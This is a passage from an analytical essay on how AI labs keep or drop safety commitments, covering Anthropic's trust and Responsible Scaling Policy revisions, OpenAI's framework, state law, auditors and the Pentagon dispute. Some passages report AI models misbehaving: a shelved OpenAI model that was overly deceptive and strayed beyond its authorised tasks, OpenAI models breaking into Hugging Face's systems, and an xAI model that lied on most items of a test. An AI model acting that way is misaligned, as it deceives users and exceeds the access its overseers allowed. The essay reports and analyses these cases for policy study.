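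He and Fried and Reiter describe the same feature. Investors will most readily agree to override the trust when a decision costs them a fortune. Their loss would be the same whether the trustees had panicked over a harmless model or correctly stopped a dangerous one. An override helps only if the people who hold it can tell these cases apart and would accept a huge loss when the model is dangerous.

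Investors might do so in some cases. A catastrophe would hurt them like everyone else, and it would also harm the thousands of other companies in which a large fund owns shares. But the lost revenue would be certain and immediate, and experts would disagree about the danger. Founders and employees understand the technology far better than a pension fund does, and are better placed to recognise a real danger. They are also more likely to have built the model, and to have most of their wealth in the company.

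An override can weaken trustees even if nobody uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trustees value a successful intervention at 6, and that an intervention which others overturn costs them 4 because they lose their authority for the future. If they expect to be overruled with probability *q*, intervening is worth

6 × (1 − *q*) − 4 × *q* = 6 − 10*q*.

The trustees should intervene only if *q* is below 0.6. Intervening is worth 1 when *q* is 0.5 and −2 when *q* is 0.8, so in the second case they would keep quiet. An observer would then see no clashes and no use of the override, which is also what they would see if the trustees agreed with management about everything.

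In the public record, the trust has done almost nothing except make appointments and consult with the company on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. There is no public sign that it has removed a director, elected one whom management opposed, or stopped Anthropic from doing anything, or that stockholders have tried to override it. The directors it chose are experienced executives and officials who are unlikely to provoke a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's. So far the trust has failed only by not acting, which is closer to what Stein-Perlman feared than to what Fried and Reiter feared, though leaving a seat unfilled is far from surrendering to investors.

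The trust also deserves little credit for the most expensive commitment Anthropic is known to have kept. When the company refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models in February 2026, Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, and the trust had elected at most three of its members. The trustees may have supported the refusal, and knowing that they would not punish it may have helped management. But the trustees did not control the board that stood by the refusal, so the main explanation must be the founders, the staff, or a calculation that refusing would benefit the company.

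The listing is better evidence in the trust's favour. A company raising more than $100 billion has a strong reason to drop terms that put buyers off, yet Anthropic kept a board majority that no investor can elect. Buyers paid $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. But investors have grown used to having little control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Demand for Anthropic's shares was also strong enough that the company may not have needed to offer better terms. Still, the prediction that a trust like this could not survive a stock market listing was wrong.

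The trust's position afterwards is stronger against investors, who can no longer outvote the founders, but not against the founders, who control the general vote and may need only their employees' agreement to overrule it. A trustee who wanted to stop Dario Amodei from releasing a model would depend on enough of his co-founders or staff disagreeing with him.

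## Safety policies that the company can rewrite

A trustee or director who wanted to stop a release would need an agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous. The labs' safety frameworks are supposed to provide one. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the main US labs promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. But each lab writes its own framework and can amend it without a regulator's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety commitment in this way, a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

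### What a framework contains

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The lab tests its models for this ability, but a model may do poorly only because the test was poor. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes to the policy that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in steps.

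The framework prescribes safeguards for models that cross the threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses software to screen requests and answers, limits who can bypass the screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and protects the model's weights from theft. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The last component is a procedure for changing the framework's text, which in Anthropic's case mattered more than all the other components.

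| | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | Who approves changes to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates, on the advice of an internal safety group; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the same group |
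| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, with no named individual | The company; the framework names no outside approver |

The entries for OpenAI's amendments and for Google DeepMind describe the frameworks that the two companies published in 2025.

Anthropic's policy makes one exception to management's control. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report. This gives the trust a veto in such cases, but the board could delete the clause after only consulting the trust.

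The people who decide whether to release a model also decide what the company's safety framework means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear, but nobody outside the company had the power to settle the matter before the release.

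Even a numerical limit leaves room for interpretation. In August 2025, Musk's company xAI set a rule that it would not release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The rule had a gap like the one in Hart's coal example, but here the company that made the commitment also decided what it covered.

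### Eight versions in under three years

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by the end of May 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise; replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case; allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
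| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its current security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause; adds published goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
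| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Some of the early changes were sensible fixes. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late in 2024 and said that the short interval between evaluations encouraged rushed work. Version 2.2 of the policy is less reassuring because, although Anthropic called it minor, it narrowed a security standard eight days before the company first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

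According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined capability levels, listed the safeguards each one required, and committed Anthropic to pausing. The pause was the policy's central promise, though the 2023 text stated it slightly indirectly. Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 the company described this more plainly as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

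Version 3.0 splits the safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is more demanding and sets out what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival. Commercial pressure to cut corners is strongest in such a race, and Anthropic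 gives that same situation as its reason for the change.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and takes "significant responsibility" for it. He gave a reason that concerned honest measurement and had little to do with rivals' behaviour. The old policy, in words that Gallagher quotes, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

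Invented numbers make the argument easier to see. Suppose that missing a real danger would cost a lab 10, and that declaring a threshold crossed obliges it to pause, at a cost of 8. If the lab puts the probability of real danger at *p*, it does better to declare only when

10 × *p* > 8,

which means when *p* is above 0.8. If a declaration obliges it only to publish more and accept outside review, at a cost of 1, it should declare as soon as *p* passes 0.1. A milder rule gets an earlier and franker warning, but less happens after the warning.

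On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced its safety policy. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding an imminent pause, because crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models but not automatically a pause.

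In the policy itself, Anthropic mainly argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

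The argument has some force, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too and made the promise anyway. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a responsible lab stops and others overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected keeping it to become too damaging.

### The critics' answers

Karnofsky maintains that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

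One person who replied to the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations with Anthropic employees, none of whom had described the commitment as depending on other companies. The person added that if the commitment had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. This objection is strong because a general right to amend a document is different from a condition attached to a promise in it, and people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public may have relied on that difference.

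Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

In a July 2024 article that Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for the largest training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. The prediction was right, but there is less evidence for the mechanism, since no public account shows an investor or supplier asking Anthropic to change the policy. Managers may have changed it without being asked because they knew what a pause would cost.

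### Broken, improved or withdrawn

Anthropic openly withdrew the promise before having to bear the full burden of keeping it, but probably did not break it. To break it, Anthropic would have had to train or release a model without the safeguards that the policy then required, and the lapses it has admitted were procedural. It announced the change on the day it took effect, published the old and new texts, and explained its reasons.

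The company did improve other parts of the policy. Every three to six months it must now publish a risk report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It also grades itself in public against a roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It has met some of them early. In October 2026 it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months before the target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A lab preoccupied with avoiding its own tripwires might have done less of this work. But the old promise covered what would happen if research on safeguards failed, and the concern was about that rather than about how much research Anthropic would do.

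Even so, Anthropic dropped the commitment while all of its founders were still at the company and the trust could appoint a majority of the board.

Under the amendment procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the change, and the board approved it after consulting the trust. The trustees had no veto. Nobody has published what advice they gave, and the trust had elected at most three directors at the time. This is consistent with the structural explanation, because the trust's power to elect directors is in the corporate charter, but Anthropic put the promise to pause in a policy that the board can change. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but not to veto amendments.

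Karnofsky and his colleagues appear to have changed the policy because they thought the new one would be safer, so their concern about AI risk did not preserve the old wording. This counts against the expectation that committed founders will keep a lab's promises fixed. Shared values may keep a company working toward the same goal while it repeatedly drops promises about how to reach it.

Commercial pressure best explains the direction of the change, because Anthropic itself cited competition and other labs moved the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI has a controlling nonprofit,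 while the other two labs belong to ordinary listed companies. If governance structure had protected such commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI should have kept theirs longer than the other two.

### A threshold crossed and a voluntary delay

The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that the field makes two years of progress in one. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website.

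METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought Anthropic might have been late. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, which over a year leaves a lab about 11 days of ordinary progress short of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. When a measurement is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, the decision depends almost entirely on the judgement of whoever has the right to make it.

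This case supports Karnofsky's argument fairly well. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, without waiting for proof from a released model. A company would be very unlikely to do that if the declaration obliged it to stop. The policy only required Anthropic to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and report on the results.

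Anthropic then paused part of its work anyway. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

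If the labs really are so close together, Anthropic has no clear lead, so its remaining promise to delay when it is ahead probably did not apply. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. It resembles what the 2023 policy would have required, but Anthropic had dropped that promise nine months earlier. This is decent evidence that a lab's leaders can choose to pause without a rule. But because no rule required the delay, Anthropic alone chose when to start it and will decide when it has done enough.

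Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so the delay did not test whether the company would defy its new stockholders. Amodei has proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

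Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Unless the company also changes its amendment procedure, it will be able to revise that policy as easily as the last one.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The provision allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

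Both companies made their promises depend on their rivals, but with different defaults. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place until the company has good evidence that a rival has behaved badly. Under Anthropic's current policy, the promise to delay takes effect only once the company has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its rivals are behaving well. Labs know little about one another's unreleased models, so they will often lack good evidence, which would leave OpenAI bound by its promise but not Anthropic.

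OpenAI's clause is still easier to use than it looks, because OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable and whether relaxing its own would add much risk. Several labs with similar clauses could also lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the least careful of the others. The requirement to admit the change publicly is probably the clause's best protection, since outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has done so.

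### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

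The "company standards" that stopped the release may well have been internal ones rather than OpenAI's published framework. The thresholds in the framework's April 2025 version concern dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a model can fail an alignment test without crossing any of them.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had the legal power to halt the release, but there is no public evidence that it did so. The two delays that Kolter described in court came months earlier. Managers may have acted partly because they expected the committee to object, but an outsider couldn't tell whether they did so for that reason or on their own judgement.

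The public account fits the safety culture explanation better. Staff ran the tests and reported bad results, and executives accepted them weeks before a planned launch. That is roughly what the IAEA's advisory group meant by safety overriding the production schedule. But OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI knew how embarrassing such behaviour could be. Management probably acted on its own staff's tests, at a time when being cautious also served the company's interests.

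OpenAI also lost little by shelving the model, since it had a later one on sale by mid-November, at most about six weeks after the planned launch. The promises to pause were originally meant for a harder case, in which a lab has to abandon a line of research because nobody knows how to make it safe.

### What the law enforces

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. These laws make a voluntary policy legally binding, but only until the developer changes it. Under SB 53, a developer can make a material change without permission, but it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

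Anthropic's promise to pause did not get even that much protection, because the company kept it in a document outside the reach of SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic, which had publicly supported the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic confirms in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. It dropped the promise from that policy in February.

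The motive for this may be reasonable. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own policy will want to give the regulator a cautious, vague one and state its ambitions elsewhere. Dean Ball, whose view Gallagher reports, thinks SB 53 is right not to prescribe the contents of a framework, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. But letting companies choose the commitments that the law will enforce gives them a reason to commit to less.

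The penalties under SB 53 are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal backing than a company's own safety policy. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it and keep the EU's AI Office informed of changes. A company that refuses to sign, or later withdraws, must still meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A lab that wanted to weaken its framework in Europe would have to consider whether the new version still satisfied the Act. However, the company would set most of the thresholds and do most of the testing itself.

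### What outside auditors can check

Labs have begun to let outsiders check their work, on varying terms. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR got much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the public has to rely on METR's word, which is still better than relying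 only on Anthropic's.

The US government has since pushed for more regular oversight. In September 2026, labs signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's practice of giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

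Auditors could help most with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, if they see the evidence before a release and can publish their disagreement. They would help less when the rules themselves are weak. Gallagher expects an auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance framework would find the company following it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to meet. She prefers the financial reporting model, in which a separate body writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that body.

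Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review, about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its own procedures. A reviewer of the February 2026 amendment would check whether management had proposed it, the board had approved it, the trustees had given their views and the company had published the new text on time. If so, the amendment would pass the review even though it withdrew the promise to pause.

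## What leaders believe, and what happens when they are replaced or change their minds

An auditor can check whether Anthropic's managers followed their own procedure for releasing a model or changing the safety policy. The decisions managers make under that procedure depend a good deal on what they think about AI's risks. According to one account, commitments last mainly because the people in charge believe in them.

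A leader's beliefs can influence a lab through ordinary management. A chief executive chooses the senior staff, who choose most of the others, so a leader who worries about dangerous models can fill a company with people who share that worry. He also sets the budget for safety research and is usually the first to interpret a vague promise. If the board hears of it later and disagrees, it has to overturn a decision he has already made. When no rule applies, he decides, as Dario Amodei did when he delayed the training of Anthropic's next model in November 2026.

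Hart's theory of incomplete contracts identifies who decides when a promise doesn't cover a situation. The belief account adds that two people with the same power may use it in opposite ways. If that is right, a commitment can disappear when a leader leaves or changes their mind, even though nobody's legal powers have changed. A sincere leader should also sometimes keep a promise at a loss when nobody could force them to.

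### Two limits on military use

The best example of a leader keeping a promise despite harmful consequences is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for the department's work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

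That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei argued partly that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He also thought the law had fallen behind. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS some AI-assisted mass surveillance was legal only because nobody had been able to use it before. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

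So the two sides said they wanted much the same thing, but they disagreed about who would decide cases the law did not clearly cover, which is the residual right in Hart's theory. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models without the limits.

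Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate of nearly $20 billion. But Anthropic told the court that all the penalties together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and even $2 billion would have been about 10% of that annual rate. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic had a reason to estimate the damage high in a lawsuit, but Hegseth had spelled out the penalties two days before Amodei refused, so Amodei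 knew roughly what he was risking.

The courts have since divided. In March 2026 the district court suspended the penalties, and in August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought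 the full court would probably grant one, but it had not decided by 20 November.

### Whose refusal was it?

The district court's statement of the undisputed facts describes a refusal by managers. Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract terms with an under secretary, Emil Michael, for three months. He and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth, and Amodei then announced the refusal. The court mentions no vote by the board or the trustees, and no claim by Anthropic that its corporate charter or its status as a public benefit corporation prevented it from agreeing. Its closest argument to this was that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

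The directors must have known about such a public dispute, and they may well have approved Amodei's refusal informally. Anthropic's legal form also helped, because the law requires its board to weigh a public benefit, which would have made it harder for a stockholder to win a suit over the lost business. Many of Anthropic's investors supported the company's position, but of six who spoke to Fortune (2026), one said he "did not agree" with it and another was disappointed to see national security matters aired in public. But nothing in the company's structure obliged Amodei to refuse, and probably no one could have sued him successfully if he had signed.

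The two limits were weaker than one would expect from the argument over them. They were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the department used its models. Amodei estimated that he accepted 98% or 99% of military uses, and he knew of no real case in which a user had run into either limit.

There is reasonable evidence that the belief came before the dispute. Anthropic had kept the same two limits in its terms for military users while relaxing others, and Amodei argued for "bright red lines" on both subjects in a long essay in January 2026, though negotiations were already under way by then. In February, the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development. The leaders' beliefs can explain both this decision and the decision to keep the military limits, since the leaders thought the limits still did some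 good and a pause by one company did not. But because beliefs can explain keeping a promise as easily as dropping one, this explanation is weak without independent evidence of what the leaders thought beforehand.

Anthropic's strong position also made the refusal less risky. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened the company. On 4 March, a day after the department formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". By April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. A lab with an equally principled chief executive but a weaker product might not have survived the same treatment, or might have signed because it expected not to survive.

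Amodei himself doesn't think this is a good way to set limits on military AI. He told CBS that private companies could not keep deciding such questions in the long term, and that Congress should decide them.

### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

Amodei had no parent company that could overrule him. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded the London lab DeepMind in 2010, gave up that freedom when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature, puts the price at $600 million and the return for early investors at 5,000%.

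The founders reportedly made it a condition that Google would not use their technology for military purposes, and Google promised an ethics board to oversee how it was deployed. Analytics India Magazine reported that the board became a point of contention. Google did not announce the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it ever restrained anyone.

The founders then spent years trying to turn these understandings into legal independence. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, they reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, explains that the proposals made little financial sense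 for a parent that had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The timing of the requests probably mattered more than how strongly the founders felt. They had the most leverage before the sale, when they could refuse to sell. Afterwards Google controlled the computers and the budget, much as the skipper in Hart and Moore's example controls the yacht. The founders could still threaten to leave with their researchers, and perhaps they did in private, but nobody had made DeepMind's staff the kind of open offer that Microsoft made OpenAI's in 2023. Hassabis stayed, and Google put him in charge of its combined AI labs in 2023.

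The DeepMind case shows that the beliefs of a lab's leaders are a weak safeguard when someone else owns the lab. The founders' beliefs may still have had some effect, because nobody knows what Google would have done with less scrupulous managers in London. The beliefs also changed. In February 2025 Hassabis co-signed the post announcing Google's revised AI principles, which no longer included its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

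### Altman on boards and regulation

Sam Altman has spoken publicly about outside control by a board and by government often enough that his statements can be compared over time.

In 2017, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, "I remain enthusiastic about the non profit structure!", in an email that Wang quotes from the trial. In June 2023, he told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI's board could fire him, and that this was important. But in February 2022, he had already shared plans with Microsoft that would have taken formal control away from the nonprofit. An investor or employee who relied on the 2023 statement would have had no way of knowing about these plans.

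In a March 2024 podcast interview, Altman called the failed attempt to dismiss him a governance failure, but said he still didn't want super-voting control of OpenAI. Later that year the company announced a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight, but it dropped the plan in May 2025. On 12 May 2026 Altman testified that he and the other founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

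Altman has said fairly consistently that no individual should control AGI, but he has been much less consistent about who should be able to stop him. Helen Toner's testimony that he resisted board oversight, if accurate, suggests that he supported the board's power more in principle than in practice.

His position on regulation changed more openly. On 16 May 2023 he asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw the licence. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, a remark he took back within two days. In March 2024 he was still calling for governments to set the rules. On 8 May 2025, when a senator asked him about a European-style system of government approval before release, he said it would be "disastrous". His principles of April 2026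 mention working with governments but do not call for licensing.

One could defend this as learning. By 2025 Chinese labs were much closer behind, and many people who had supported licensing in 2023 worried about its effect on the race. Self-interest could also explain it. A licensing agency in 2023 would have burdened OpenAI's smaller competitors more than OpenAI, and approval before release in 2025 would have slowed OpenAI. Both explanations predict the same change, so we can't tell from the statements alone which is right.

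### Judging sincerity from outside

Even people who have worked with a leader for years can disagree about what he believes, and an investor reading a mission statement has far less evidence. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei attributed his departure from OpenAI to distrust and dishonesty there. Sutskever and Murati, who worked closely with Altman, both accused him of misleading people, while hundreds of colleagues supported him.

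A leader's sacrifices are better evidence of his motives than his statements. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, which at the time was a nonprofit with no shares to offer. That choice was good evidence of his motives when he made it. His OpenAI stake is now worth more than a thousand times the annual salary he refused. The early sacrifice is weak evidence of how anyone would act with that much money to lose, and most of the leading labs' founders are now in a similar position.

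A rival's praise is somewhat informative because it is against his interest. On 27 February 2026, hours before the Pentagon's deadline, Altman told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and "they really do care about safety", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). He also suggested that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amodei called the safeguards in it "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. Both chief executives had said they held nearly the same belief, but only Amodei's company suffered for it. This counts in Amodei's favour, though Altman may have thought that he had secured the same limits by negotiating.

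Leaders' beliefs can also shift toward their interests without anyone lying. A chief executive hears arguments for going faster every day from people he respects, and his company's survival may depend on accepting some of them. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Altman and Amodei were both retreating from their warnings about mass job losses while preparing to take their companies public. A change of view that comes just as it becomes profitable deserves more suspicion than one that hurts the company, though the two men's forecasts may simply have changed.

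Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An ordinary company would be unlikely to volunteer this. Yet Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he took it to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later Amodei announced a six-week training delay that no other lab had agreed to match, so in this case the prospectus had made the company look less committed than it turned out to be.

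### When the believer leaves

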